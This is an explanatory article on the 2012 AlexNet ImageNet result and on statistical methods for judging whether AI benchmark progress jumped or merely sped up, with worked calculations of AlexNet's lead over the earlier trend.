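# What Changed Abruptly After the 2012 Deep Learning Results: Benchmarks, Research Methods, Money and Use

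## The 2012 result and the four changes it could stand for

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, which are programs that adjust millions of internal numbers until their outputs match a large set of worked examples. Most of what people now call AI is built with it. Histories of its rise usually start in autumn 2012, when three researchers at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, entered such a network in the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a yearly contest in naming the objects in photographs. Their network, now called AlexNet, won. With five guesses per photograph, it missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

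The 2012 result comes from one test. In many accounts it also stands for a change in how researchers work, the money that went into AI, and the arrival of AI in ordinary products. Each of these has its own records and dates.

### The contest

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li began in 2006, hoping to cover every noun in English, according to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025). Her group took nouns from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, searched the web for matching pictures, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to confirm that each picture showed the thing searched for. By October 2012 the collection held about 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories, according to the organisers' workshop slides, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012* (Deng, Berg and colleagues,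 2012).

The contest, which began in 2010, used part of this: 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. An older competition, PASCAL VOC, had set the pattern of yearly rounds in 2005, but it had only 20 categories and, in 2010, fewer than 20,000 images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the exact counts for 2012. Teams received 1,281,167 training photographs, each with one label, with between 732 and 1,300 photographs per category. They had another 50,000 labelled photographs for checking their programs during development. The test used 100,000 further photographs, whose labels the organisers kept secret. Each team ran its program on these and submitted the answers for grading. In 2012 the training data came out on 16 June and the deadline was 30 September. The teams met at a workshop in Florence on 12 October,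 and ImageNet (2012) released the full results the next day.

The grade is the top-5 error: the share of test images for which the correct label is not among the program's five best guesses. In symbols,

error = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ)

Here N is the number of test images, Cᵢ is the correct label of image i, and cᵢ₁ to cᵢ₅ are the five guesses. The function d equals 0 when a guess matches the label and 1 when it does not. The formula takes the minimum of d over the five guesses, so an image counts as correct if any of them matches its label. A program that picked five different categories at random would have an error of 99.5%.

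Programs were allowed five guesses because the organisers could afford only one label per photograph. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture that contains both a strawberry and an apple but is labelled only "strawberry". With a single guess, a program that correctly answered "apple" would be marked wrong. Extra guesses make this less likely. In the early rounds the organisers also computed the stricter top-1 error, which counts only the first guess, and a third measure that penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers kept only the top-5 error.

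An average over 1,000 categories hides large differences between them. Deng and colleagues showed the workshop that, across all the 2012 entries, programs missed geysers in about 0.2% of photographs and ladles in about 88%. Canines made up 130 of the 1,000 categories, because the organisers had replaced 90 categories with breeds of dog that year. They had changed 321 the year before. The categories therefore varied from round to round, though the rules and scale stayed much the same. Wrong labels were a smaller worry, as the organisers found five mistakes when they checked 1,500 test images by hand.

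### How programs recognised objects before

The winners of 2010 and 2011 relied on hand-crafted features, which are image measurements that people designed and a fairly simple classifier then used. The best known is SIFT, which essentially tallies how much edge runs in each direction in each block of a small patch of the picture. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, count it as an advantage of the older method that a person can look at such a feature and understand it.

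*Compressed Fisher Vectors for Large-Scale Image Classification* sets out the further steps from patches to an answer. The program described a large number of patches, encoded the descriptions as one long list of numbers, and pooled them into a single signature for the whole image. A popular encoding method kept a fixed stock of typical patches and counted how often each appeared. The Fisher vector was a finer alternative that used a statistical model of image patches in general and recorded how the patches of a particular photograph differed from it. These signatures were big. One Oxford group in the 2012 contest used Fisher vectors of about 135,000 numbers each. Finally, a classifier, usually a support vector machine, learned from the labelled examples where to draw a boundary between the signatures of one category and those of the rest.

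According to ImageNet, the 2010 winning team, led by the company NEC and the University of Illinois, used SIFT and a texture measurement called LBP, encoded them in two ways, and classified the images with a support vector machine. Xerox's European research centre won in 2011 with compressed Fisher vectors. The 2012 runner-up, a University of Tokyo group, combined Fisher vectors from four kinds of hand-designed measurement and took a weighted sum of the classifiers' scores.

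So these systems did learn from data, but only after people had decided what to measure in a picture. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the representation these measurements produced was the most important part of the pipeline, and until 2012 it was calculated mostly mechanically. Many researchers thought it had to be done this way. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, because reviewers said a neural network offers no insight into how to design a vision system.

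### What the Toronto team entered

AlexNet is a convolutional network, a neural network that learns its own image features from labelled examples. It takes in the raw colour values of the pixels. The team prepared the photographs only by shrinking and cropping them to a standard size and subtracting the average brightness values.

The first layer consists of 96 filters, which are small grids of numbers 11 pixels wide and 11 high. The program slides each filter across the picture, and at each position it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. A high sum means that this spot resembles the filter's pattern. This produces 96 maps, each showing where one pattern occurs. The second layer slides its own filters over those maps and so responds to combinations of patterns, and three more layers do the same. Three further layers then combine the results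 from the whole picture, and the last of them gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories, of which the five most probable are the five guesses.

The filters began as random numbers and developed their patterns during training, without anyone choosing them. The program took 128 photographs at a time and compared its probabilities with the true labels. It then used backpropagation, a procedure that had excited researchers in the 1980s, to work out how each of the network's 60 million adjustable numbers had contributed to the error, and shifted them all slightly to reduce it. It went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times, which took five to six days on two graphics processors. These chips were built for 3D graphics, but they suit neural networks because they perform many multiplications at once. Hsu writes that the computer stood in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house.

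A network with 60 million adjustable numbers can fit its training pictures closely and still do badly on new ones. The team reduced this risk in two main ways. It trained the network on random crops and mirror images of the photographs, so that exactly the same picture seldom appeared twice. It also used dropout, which switched off each unit in two of the later layers with a probability of one half every time a training picture was processed, to stop units from relying too heavily on one another.

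Few of the ingredients were new in 2012. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes AlexNet as largely an evolutionary improvement on LeNet, a convolutional network of 1995, with far more data and much faster hardware. In 2011 a Swiss laboratory won four image recognition contests with DanNet, another convolutional network trained on graphics processors, though on smaller datasets. Even the features AlexNet learned were partly familiar, since its first-layer filters picked out edges at various angles and blobs of colour, much like filters that people had designed. The older method lacked AlexNet's stack of learned layers on top of these filters.

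Retellings of the headline figure tend to omit that the winning entry averaged seven networks, two of which had first trained on the much larger full ImageNet collection of 15 million images. ImageNet's 2012 results table also lists an entry from the same team that used only the data supplied for the contest and had an error of 16.4%. A single network of the kind described above had an error of 18.2%, according to Krizhevsky and colleagues. Any of these would have won comfortably, but the winning margin differs by up to three percentage points depending on which is used.

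The team, which competed as SuperVision, also won the contest's second task, which was to name the object and draw a box around it. The Tokyo group won the third task, telling dog breeds apart, which SuperVision did not enter.

### Four things to count

Writers move quickly from this result to claims about much larger changes. *Deep Learning for Scene Classification* (2021) reports AlexNet's margin over hand-engineered features and claims in the same sentence that it "triggered the recent revolution in AI". Hsu writes that the network "kick-started" today's prevailing approach to AI. The epilogue that Krizhevsky and colleagues added to their reprint covers the habits of vision researchers, products at Google and Facebook, and later error rates in a few lines. Russakovsky and colleagues are more careful, calling 2012 a turning point for large-scale object recognition, which is one problem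 within computer vision.

The larger claims may well be true, but they concern quantities that can change independently. In a hypothetical contest for programs that read handwritten prescriptions, the best program misreads 20 in 100 for three years, and in the fourth year a new one misreads 8. Pharmacists still type in every prescription themselves, because the law makes them answerable for mistakes and the software doesn't work with their tills. Six years later the law changes, and half the pharmacies buy such a program within months, though the best score has barely improved since the fourth year. Either year could correctly be called the one when prescription reading "broke through", depending on whether the term refers to accuracy or use.

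For AI after 2012 there are four such series.

**The test score** counts mistakes on a benchmark, a fixed test whose scores let people compare systems and follow progress over time. The organisers withhold the labels and do the counting, so a team cannot inflate its own score. This makes the score the cleanest of the four records, but it is also the narrowest, because a history of winning scores covers only the best entry in each round. In 2012 there were only 30 submissions, from 107 registrations. A yearly contest adds one data point a year, so it can date a change only to within a year unless researchers publish results on the same images between contests.

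**Researchers' choice of method** can be measured by adoption share, the fraction of papers or contest teams that use a given method. Contest organisers can calculate it from the descriptions that teams submit with their results, and anyone willing to read a conference's papers can do the same for those. The counter has to choose a population, since the share among vision researchers may differ from the share across all of AI, and has to define what qualifies as use. One team in the 2010 ImageNet contest used a neural network to shrink a set of hand-crafted features before another method did the classifying, and its entry had an error of 98.8%, hardly better than guessing. A loose definition would misleadingly count that team as an early adopter of neural networks.

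**Money and hiring** covers investment in young companies, the prices large firms pay to acquire small ones, research budgets, job advertisements and pay. No single body tracks all of this. Commercial data firms record investment rounds, companies disclose some sums in their accounts, and journalists find out others. Prices of private deals often stay secret. The totals also depend on which companies the compilers classify as AI companies, and a firm that starts describing itself as one can raise the total without changing what it does. Investors and companies also spend on the basis of expectations, so these figures can rise before there is any working technology.

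**Use in the world.** Use can mean either deployment or diffusion. Deployment means putting a method into a product or service that people use. The evidence for it is usually an announcement in which the company gives a date but seldom says how much the method matters to the product. Diffusion means the spread of a deployed technology across firms and users. Statistical offices and survey companies measure it by asking samples of businesses or individuals whether they use AI, and the results depend on the definition of AI in the question. The two measures can differ enormously. A company could deploy a new method to a billion users in a week, and a survey of firms the following month would count one more adopter.

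## How to tell a jump from a faster trend

Any of these four series can rise abruptly in two ways. In a step, the level shifts once and then the series continues at its old rate of change. In a change of slope, the series continues at a new rate. On a hypothetical test, the best score rises by 2 points a year until year 3 and then follows one of two courses.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
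|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Step of 10 points in year 4 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 28 | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| Slope rises from 2 to 5 after year 4 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 23 | 28 | 33 |

By year 7 the two courses are one point apart, so someone who compared only years 3 and 7 could hardly tell which had happened. By year 10 they are at 40 and 48, and the gap keeps growing.

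### Measuring a jump in years

A ten-point fall in an error rate and a doubling of investment have no common unit. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, gets round this by converting jumps into time. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* takes the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to cover the same ground, and subtracts the years that really passed:

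jump in years = (new value − last value) / past yearly rate − years since the last value

In the group's example, a series last stood at 600 units and had been growing by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and subtracting the 5 years that passed gives a jump of 95 years. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, progress that only catches up with the old trend doesn't count as a jump. If a century passes with no progress and then all the progress expected in that century arrives at once, the jump is zero.

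AI Impacts calls a jump of at least 10 years "substantial" and one of at least 100 years "large". A researcher then labels the jump "robust" if they judge that the new point clearly departs from an established trend. This label exists because a point off the trend line is not very surprising when the earlier data are sparse or irregular.

The past rate also depends on judgement. The researcher decides which stretch of data counts as the current trend and whether it is linear or exponential, then calculates the average rate of progress between the first and last points of that stretch. The researcher needs at least two earlier points to compare a new one against. AI Impacts keeps the same baseline after a single jump, but after two in a row it generally accepts that faster growth has begun and starts a new trend at the third point.

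In the table above, the step is a jump of 5 years (12 points is 6 years of progress at 2 points a year, minus the one year that passed). The steeper trend never shows a jump of more than 1.5 years, although it ends up just as far ahead. So the measure detects steps well but can almost entirely miss a change in slope.

Measuring a jump in years of progress at the past rate can also mislead, because a slower past rate makes the same gain look larger. Suppose a score rises from 50 to 50.5 over ten years and then gains 5.5 points in one year. That puts it 109 years ahead of the trend. Had it risen from 50 to 55 over the same ten years, the same gain would have put it 10 years ahead. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) puts the Eiffel Tower roughly 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built, a record that had barely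 moved since the pyramids. Against the trend in the tallest freestanding structures then existing, several of which were recent, the tower was 54 years ahead.

A fast baseline causes the opposite problem when the score has a limit, because even a perfect result can fall short of the 10-year threshold. If an error rate is 30% and has been falling by 3 points a year, the trend predicts 27% for the next year, so a program that made no mistakes that year would be only 9 years ahead of the trend.

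The size of a jump also depends on whether progress is measured on a linear or a logarithmic scale. Suppose a quantity grows from 100 to 400 in twenty years and reaches 1,600 five years later. On a linear scale, the past rate is 15 units a year, so the quantity is 75 years ahead of the trend. On a logarithmic scale, it is only 15 years ahead, because it quadrupled in both periods. For falling error rates, a logarithmic scale tends to make the jump larger. An error rate that drops from 40% to 20% over ten years and to 5% a year later is 6.5 years ahead of the trend in percentage points but 19 years ahead in halvings. AI Impacts found that the choice of curve made a similar difference for the SS Great Eastern, a giant civilian ship of 1858. The ship was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. A hyperbola climbs towards infinity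 at a fixed date, and it fitted the earlier ships better.

Sometimes no scale is clearly right. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues this about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining many AI benchmarks into one number. The essay compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same gain in ability as going from 115 to 130. Whether progress on such an index looks straight or explosive depends partly on the assumptions behind the scale. A jump that shows up on both linear and logarithmic scales is therefore much better evidence of an abrupt change than one that appears only on a particular scale.

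The ImageNet contest had only two rounds before 2012, and with so few earlier points, small measurement errors can greatly change the estimated jump. Suppose the best scores in two yearly rounds were 60 and 62, each of which could be off by a point, and the best score in the third was 70. The jump would then equal 3 years of progress at the past rate. But if the true scores in the first two rounds were 59 and 63, it would be less than one year, and if both were 61, the past rate would be zero and the jump infinite.

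### What AI Impacts found in 38 trends

AI Impacts developed the measure to see how often technologies jump, as a baseline for what to expect of AI. The group applied it to 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to book production. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a hundred years or more. The trends had 88 jumps in total, 39 of them large.

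These totals make jumps look more common than they are. Many of the trends overlap. Columbus's second voyage counts as three jumps, one each for the speed of carrying passengers, messages and military payloads across the Atlantic. Royal Navy ships account for 17 jumps, because AI Impacts measured their size by both tonnage and displacement, and all 17 disappear if the expected trend is a hyperbola. The 88 jumps came from 63 separate events. The researchers judged only 20 of the 88 robust, and only ten events produced a jump that was both robust and large. One of them was the nuclear bomb, which was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive.

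Some famous advances produced no substantial jump in the metrics that AI Impacts checked. Deaths from syphilis in the United States did not fall abruptly enough to count as one when penicillin arrived, and the ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet's improvement in the ImageNet error rate was also too small, equal to less than ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

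The group also sorted the trends by what they measure. Technical metrics measure basic physical quantities, such as light intensity, and product metrics measure usable goods, such as ships. Industry metrics, such as total book production, cover a whole industry, and societal metrics, such as deaths from a disease, cover society at large. The group also separated features, which are desirable but not the main purpose, from proxies for performance or overall value. Ship size is a feature, while cotton ginned per worker per day is a performance proxy. AI Impacts gives counts only for combinations of the two divisions, and it pooled the rarer combinations, including all the industry and societal metrics.

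| Kind of metric | Trends | Trends with a jump of 10+ years | Jumps of 10+ years | Trends with a jump of 100+ years | Jumps of 100+ years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 | 73 | 11 | 32 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Product performance proxy | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All other combinations | 8 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Product features account for 73 of the 88 jumps. The six trends that measure how well a product does its main job had two jumps in total, neither of them large. This fits the idea that a single feature is easier to push far ahead than overall performance, since a builder can make a ship enormous if he doesn't need it to make a profit, but six trends is a small sample. There is even less evidence for industry and society, because all five jumps in the bottom row come from one series, on book production. The table is therefore little help in judging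 how abruptly investment or the use of a technology normally changes.

A more basic reason for caution, which AI Impacts states itself, is that its researchers were looking for jumps. They asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. They describe the resulting set as probably "heavily skewed" towards large jumps and treat the frequency of jumps in it as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. If 40 series contain no real jumps but noise creates an apparent jump in four of them, someone who collects only striking charts will find those four and may conclude that technologies always jump. The same suspicion applies to any benchmark that became famous because of a sudden result.

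Several of the jumps came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. A superconductor discovered in 1987 was 140 years ahead of the trend in the highest temperature at which any material superconducts. Around the same time, the rate at which that record rose went from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. Describing the jump as 140 years of past progress leaves out this change in rate.

### Separating the step from the slope

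A regression can estimate both at once. It fits this equation to the data:

y = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D

y is the quantity of interest, t is time and T is the date of the event. D is 0 before T and 1 from then on, so the last two terms are zero before the event and the series follows a straight line with starting level a and slope b. At T the series jumps by c. After that its slope is b + d per year, so d is the change in slope. In the opening table, the step course has c = 10 and d = 0, and the steeper course has c = 0 and d = 3.

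Public health researchers often use this equation to judge a new law or policy, such as Chile's lower alcohol limit for drivers, and call the design an interrupted time series. Real data scatter around the lines, so Turner, Korevaar and colleagues (2023), in *Effect estimates can be accurately calculated with data digitally extracted*, add an error term in which each error depends partly on the one before. They also tested whether the method works when a publication gives only a chart. Four people used software to click on the data points in 43 graphs, and the researchers found no important differences between the steps and slopes estimated from these readings and those estimated from the original data.

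The equation has four unknowns, so fitting it requires at least two points on each side of T. With exactly two, the lines pass through every point, leaving no scatter to judge the uncertainty from. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* (van Leeuwen, Lugtig and Feskens, 2024) gives rules of thumb of at least six, eight or twelve points on each side.

Their own data show what can go wrong with fewer dates. They had maths scores for more than 42,000 Dutch pupils before and after the school closures of 2020, but only eight scores per pupil. The basic equation gave a change of slope of −7.3, meaning that pupils learned more slowly afterwards. When the researchers allowed for learning to slow naturally as children get older, the figure became +24.8. Adding a separate step for a second closure raised it to +38.5. Small changes to the equation thus changed the result greatly, despite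 the large number of pupils. In simulations, van Leeuwen and colleagues found that the chance of detecting a step depends mostly on the sample size, whereas the chance of detecting a change of slope depends on the number of dates. Adding test images to a yearly contest therefore can't make up for having too few rounds to detect a change of slope.

Yearly data can also make a faster trend look like a jump. Suppose a score has been rising by 2 points a year, and then rises by one point a month from January to December. Someone who sees only the December figures will find a 12-point gain and probably call it a jump. The monthly figures would show a steeper slope without a jump. AI Impacts' recording rule can exaggerate abruptness in the same way, because it assigns progress made at an unknown time between 2010 and 2015 to 2015.

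Irregular release dates create a different bias. If companies release models more often, a chart with one point per release can show faster progress for that reason alone. Epoch AI tried to correct for this in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) by repeating its analysis with daily values, which it filled in between one record-setting model and the next.

The same analysis is a recent example of a step and a change of slope together. On three of four measures of AI ability, the best fit was two separate lines, one for ordinary language models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves fitted each measure nearly as well, so it is unclear whether there was a step. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, but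 it had only about a year of data from before the change, so a break would be hard to detect. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes one of the other three measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a change of slope alone, a 90% acceleration in April 2024.

So far T has been a known date. Analysts who don't have one often try every possible date and keep the one that fits best, which makes it easy to find a break in noise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested such a search on simulated data in which progress never sped up. The search falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. Analysts can guard against this by estimating how often a search would find an equally strong break by chance. *TasteVal* (2026), a comparison of AI systems with human experts on research judgement,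 did this for one of its series. The best-fitting break was at 11 December 2025, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), so *TasteVal* kept a single trend line. For AlexNet, the date is fixed in advance at autumn 2012, which avoids the problem as long as analysts don't move it to fit a particular series.

The baseline trend also needs to stay fixed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that if analysts keep updating the trend they compare with, a steady acceleration may never register as a break. If progress speeds up by 10% every year, each year is only 10% faster than the last, but after eight years the pace has more than doubled. AI Impacts starts a new trend at the third point, which has the same drawback but prevents one lasting change of pace from being counted as several separate jumps.

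Even a clear, well-dated step doesn't show what caused it. The regression counts the whole change at T as the effect of the event, including any part caused by something else that happened around then.

### Adoption shares

Straight lines suit shares badly, because a share cannot pass 100%. New methods typically spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the reluctant remain. The usual description is the logistic curve:

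share = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

K is the ceiling at which the share levels off, m is the date at which it reaches half the ceiling, and k sets the speed. Speed is commonly measured as the time the share takes to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. The term e^(−k(t − m)) equals 9 at 10% of the ceiling, ln 9 / k years before the midpoint, and 1/9 at 90%, ln 9 / k years after it. The rise therefore takes 2 × ln 9 / k, or 4.39/k years, which is 6.3 years with k = 0.7 and 2.9 years with k = 1.5.

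The choice of 10% and 90% is a convention. Levinson, in *The ‘b’s’ Knees* (2026), compares it with other rules for dating the fast phase of a logistic curve and shows that each amounts to a different pair of percentages. For a curve with k = 0.5, the 10–90% rule gives a fast phase of 8.8 years. A rule that uses the points where the curve bends most sharply, at about 21% and 79%, gives 5.3 years. Two studies of the same data could therefore differ by more than three years on how long the fast phase lasted.

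A logistic curve can also seem to have a break when nothing about the process has changed. With k = 0.7 and a ceiling of 100%, the share in successive years is about 3%, 6%, 11%, 20%, 33% and 50%. The yearly gain grows from 3 percentage points to 17, although k stays the same. Levinson fitted three connected straight lines to a smooth logistic curve with its midpoint in 2012 and used a computer to choose where the lines met. The fit placed breaks in 2006 and 2017, although nothing about the curve changed in either year. For an adoption share, a shift in k is a better sign of a real change.

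The early part of the curve looks almost exponential, since the share nearly doubles in each of the first few years. Forecasts based on it can therefore be very wrong. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted logistic curves to measurements of AI ability that the evaluation group METR had used for an exponential trend. The logistic curves projected a plateau in the near future, while METR's trend projected ever faster growth.

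A similar uncertainty affects the ceiling of an adoption share. If 36% of papers use a method, its rise is 90% complete if the share will level off at 40%, but only 36% complete if it will level off at 100%. Only data from after the curve has flattened can show where the ceiling is, so the 10–90% time is far more reliable for a finished transition than for one still under way.

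## The ImageNet error rate before and after 2012

The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell in every round, both before and after AlexNet. The table lists each year's best entry among those that used only the photographs the organisers supplied, so it gives 16.4% for AlexNet rather than the better-known 15.3%.

| Year | Winner | Method | Top-5 error | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of the previous error |
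|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and University of Illinois | Hand-crafted features | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | Hand-crafted features | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | Convolutional network | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai, a start-up | Convolutional network | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | Convolutional network | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
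| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | Convolutional network | about 4.5% | – | – |

The last figure, used in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), is rougher than the others. It comes from a single ResNet network tested on the practice photographs, whose labels the teams already had. Teams usually submit an average of several networks, which does better, so the winning entry probably made fewer mistakes. The calculations below stop at 2014.

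Chance in the choice of test photographs had little effect on the error rates. Russakovsky and colleagues drew photographs at random from the test set, allowing repeats, to make a new set of the same size, and scored each leading entry on it. They did this at least 20,000 times. 99.9% of the resulting error rates fell between 16.04% and 16.80% for AlexNet and between 25.71% and 26.65% for the runner-up, a gap of almost nine percentage points between the two ranges. The 2013 and 2014 winners have similarly narrow ranges. These ranges don't reflect the effect of choosing different categories or having different competitors, which are larger sources of doubt.

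The lead over the runner-up, which most accounts of 2012 quote, is a poor measure of progress because it depends on who else enters. *ImageNet classification* (Lin, Lv and colleagues, 2010), the winners' slides from the first round, gives an error of 28.2% for the winners and 33.6% for the next team, a lead of 5.4 points between two teams that both used hand-crafted features. AlexNet's lead in 2012 was 9.8 points. The winner led by only 1.2 points in 2013 and 0.7 in 2014, although the error rate was still falling fast.

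### How far ahead of the trend AlexNet was

The calculation in AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* converts the 2012 result into years of past progress on three scales. On the raw scale, the past rate is the 2.4 points by which the error fell between 2010 and 2011. It then fell by 9.4 points in one year:

(25.8 − 16.4) / 2.4 − 1 = 2.9 years

The second scale uses logarithms to base 2 and so counts halvings of the error. Between 2010 and 2011 the error went through log₂(28.2 / 25.8) = 0.128 of a halving, and in the following year through log₂(25.8 / 16.4) = 0.654:

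0.654 / 0.128 − 1 = 4.1 years

The third scale uses the reciprocal of the error rate, which is the average number of photographs a program gets through per mistake. This number rose from 3.55 in 2010 to 3.88 in 2011 and 6.10 in 2012:

(6.10 − 3.88) / (3.88 − 3.55) − 1 = 5.7 years

AlexNet was about 3, 4 or 6 years ahead. The 15.3% entry would instead give 3.4, 4.9 and 7.1 years, and the team's single network, which had an 18.2% error rate, would give 2.2, 2.9 and 3.9. All of these are below the 10 years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump.

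AI Impacts considers the second and third scales more plausible than the first, because getting from 50% to 49% should be easier than getting from 2% to 1%. Human scores support this. One person tested by Russakovsky and colleagues practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 from the test set and got 5.1% wrong. A second, who practised on only 100, got 12.0% of a smaller sample wrong. Five untrained people who tried the task for AI Impacts had a median error of 19%. These groups are tiny, but their scores suggest that a program has little room to improve once its error rate reaches a few per cent, and that the rate could not have kept falling by 9.4 points a year for long.

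No program could have reached the 10-year threshold on the raw scale, because at 2.4 points a year, even one that made no mistakes in 2012 would have been only 9.8 years ahead of the trend. To qualify, AlexNet would have needed an error rate of about 9.7% on the logarithmic scale, or about 13.3% on the reciprocal scale, which it missed by about three points. Its failure to reach the threshold is therefore informative only on these two scales.

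### Why two earlier rounds make a weak baseline

All three results use the change between 2010 and 2011 as the divisor. The earlier record has only those two points, so a straight line, an exponential curve and a hyperbola all fit it perfectly, which is why AI Impacts calls its shape "entirely ambiguous". More rounds before 2012 would have shown which scale turns the old trend into a straight line, but without them the scale has to be chosen by general reasoning about error rates.

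The past rate of improvement is just as uncertain. Different teams won the first two rounds, and the 2010 winner did not enter in 2011, so the 2.4 points are the difference between two groups' programs a year apart. If Xerox had scored 27.0% in 2011, 1.2 points worse than it did, the past rate would have been 1.2 points a year and AlexNet would have been 7.8 years ahead on the raw scale.

Basing the trend on a single team's progress instead gives a very different estimate. Xerox came second in 2010 with 33.6% and improved by 7.8 points to win in 2011. At that rate, AlexNet was only 0.2 years ahead of the trend on the raw scale, 0.7 on the logarithmic scale and 1.5 on the reciprocal scale. The University of Tokyo group improved from 44.6% to 36.0% and then to 26.2% in 2012. Its 9.8-point gain in 2012 was slightly larger than AlexNet's over the previous winner, and the group used only hand-crafted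 features.

Teams that start far behind can improve quickly by adopting what already works, so these rates exaggerate how fast the best systems were improving. The best score in each round is still the fairer measure. But a baseline of only two points supports the claim that AlexNet was several years ahead of the old trend much better than it supports any specific number of years.

### A step or a change of slope

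After AlexNet reached 16.4% in 2012, the error rate fell faster than it had before 2012, to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. If it had resumed its earlier decline of 2.4 percentage points a year, it would have been 14.0% in 2013 and 11.6% in 2014. If it had instead fallen by 9% of its value each year, as it had before, it would have been 15.0% and 13.7%.

How much of the change was a one-time step depends on the scale. On the raw scale, an interrupted time series regression with the break fixed at 2012 gives a one-time drop of about 7 percentage points, and the yearly fall doubles from 2.4 to 4.9 points. On the logarithmic scale, the 2012 error is about 28% lower than the old trend predicts, and the yearly fall rises from 9% to 36%. The change in slope matters more on the logarithmic scale, because the step equals less than nine months of progress at the new rate.

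A simpler account fits the logarithmic series almost as well. If the error had started to fall by a constant 36% a year after the 2011 round, it would have been 16.5% in 2012, 10.5% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. The first and last figures almost match the actual scores, and the middle one is about a point too low. On this account, 2012 was the first year of a faster trend and an ordinary year within it. Although AlexNet brought the largest fall in percentage points, GoogLeNet brought the largest proportional fall.

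AI Impacts' formula gives similar results when applied to the later rounds with the baseline left at the 2010–11 rate. On the logarithmic scale, the 2013 result is 2.8 years ahead of the trend and the 2014 result is 5.3 years ahead, compared with 4.1 for AlexNet. On the reciprocal scale, the 2014 result is about 18 years ahead, which would count as a substantial jump. Hardly anyone dates the break to 2014, and a researcher who had accepted by then that a new trend had begun would measure a much smaller jump.

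The series has only two rounds before 2012 and three from 2012 on, which is too few to settle whether the change was abrupt. The scores are also yearly, so a leap in the summer of 2012 would look the same as twelve months of faster progress.

Two changes in the entries could have made the later falls look bigger. One is that teams averaged the predictions of more networks, but scores for single networks suggest this was not the main reason. The Toronto team's single network had an error of 18.2% on the practice photographs. On the test set, a single Clarifai network had an error of 12.5% in 2013, according to ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013), and ImageNet lists a single Oxford network at 8.4% in 2014. Those are falls of 31% and 33%, close to the rate for the winning entries. The other change is that the number of teams grew from 24 in 2013 to 36 in 2014. More attempts tend to produce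 a better best score, but the size of that effect is hard to estimate.

### Whether the scores are comparable

The contest's categories changed in 2011 and 2012, just as the baseline was forming. Russakovsky and colleagues treat all five years as comparable because the contest's scale stayed the same, but its difficulty may have changed. In 2011 the organisers removed scenes such as "New Zealand beach", whose position in a picture is hard to mark, and in 2012 they added dog breeds that differ only in detail. The test photographs stayed the same from 2012 to 2014, so comparisons within those years are much safer.

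Krizhevsky and colleagues avoided the problem by also testing a network on the 2010 photographs, whose labels the organisers had made public. On that test set, the 2010 winner had an error of 28.2%. The best method published since then, which classified Fisher vectors as the 2011 winner did, had 25.7%, and their convolutional network had 17.0%. If the three results are treated as a year apart, the network was 2.5 years ahead of the trend on the raw scale, 3.5 on the logarithmic scale and 4.8 on the reciprocal scale. Most of the jump therefore remains when the categories are fixed, although these figures are somewhat lower than AI Impacts', partly because the 17.0% comes from one network, whereas the contest entry averaged five.

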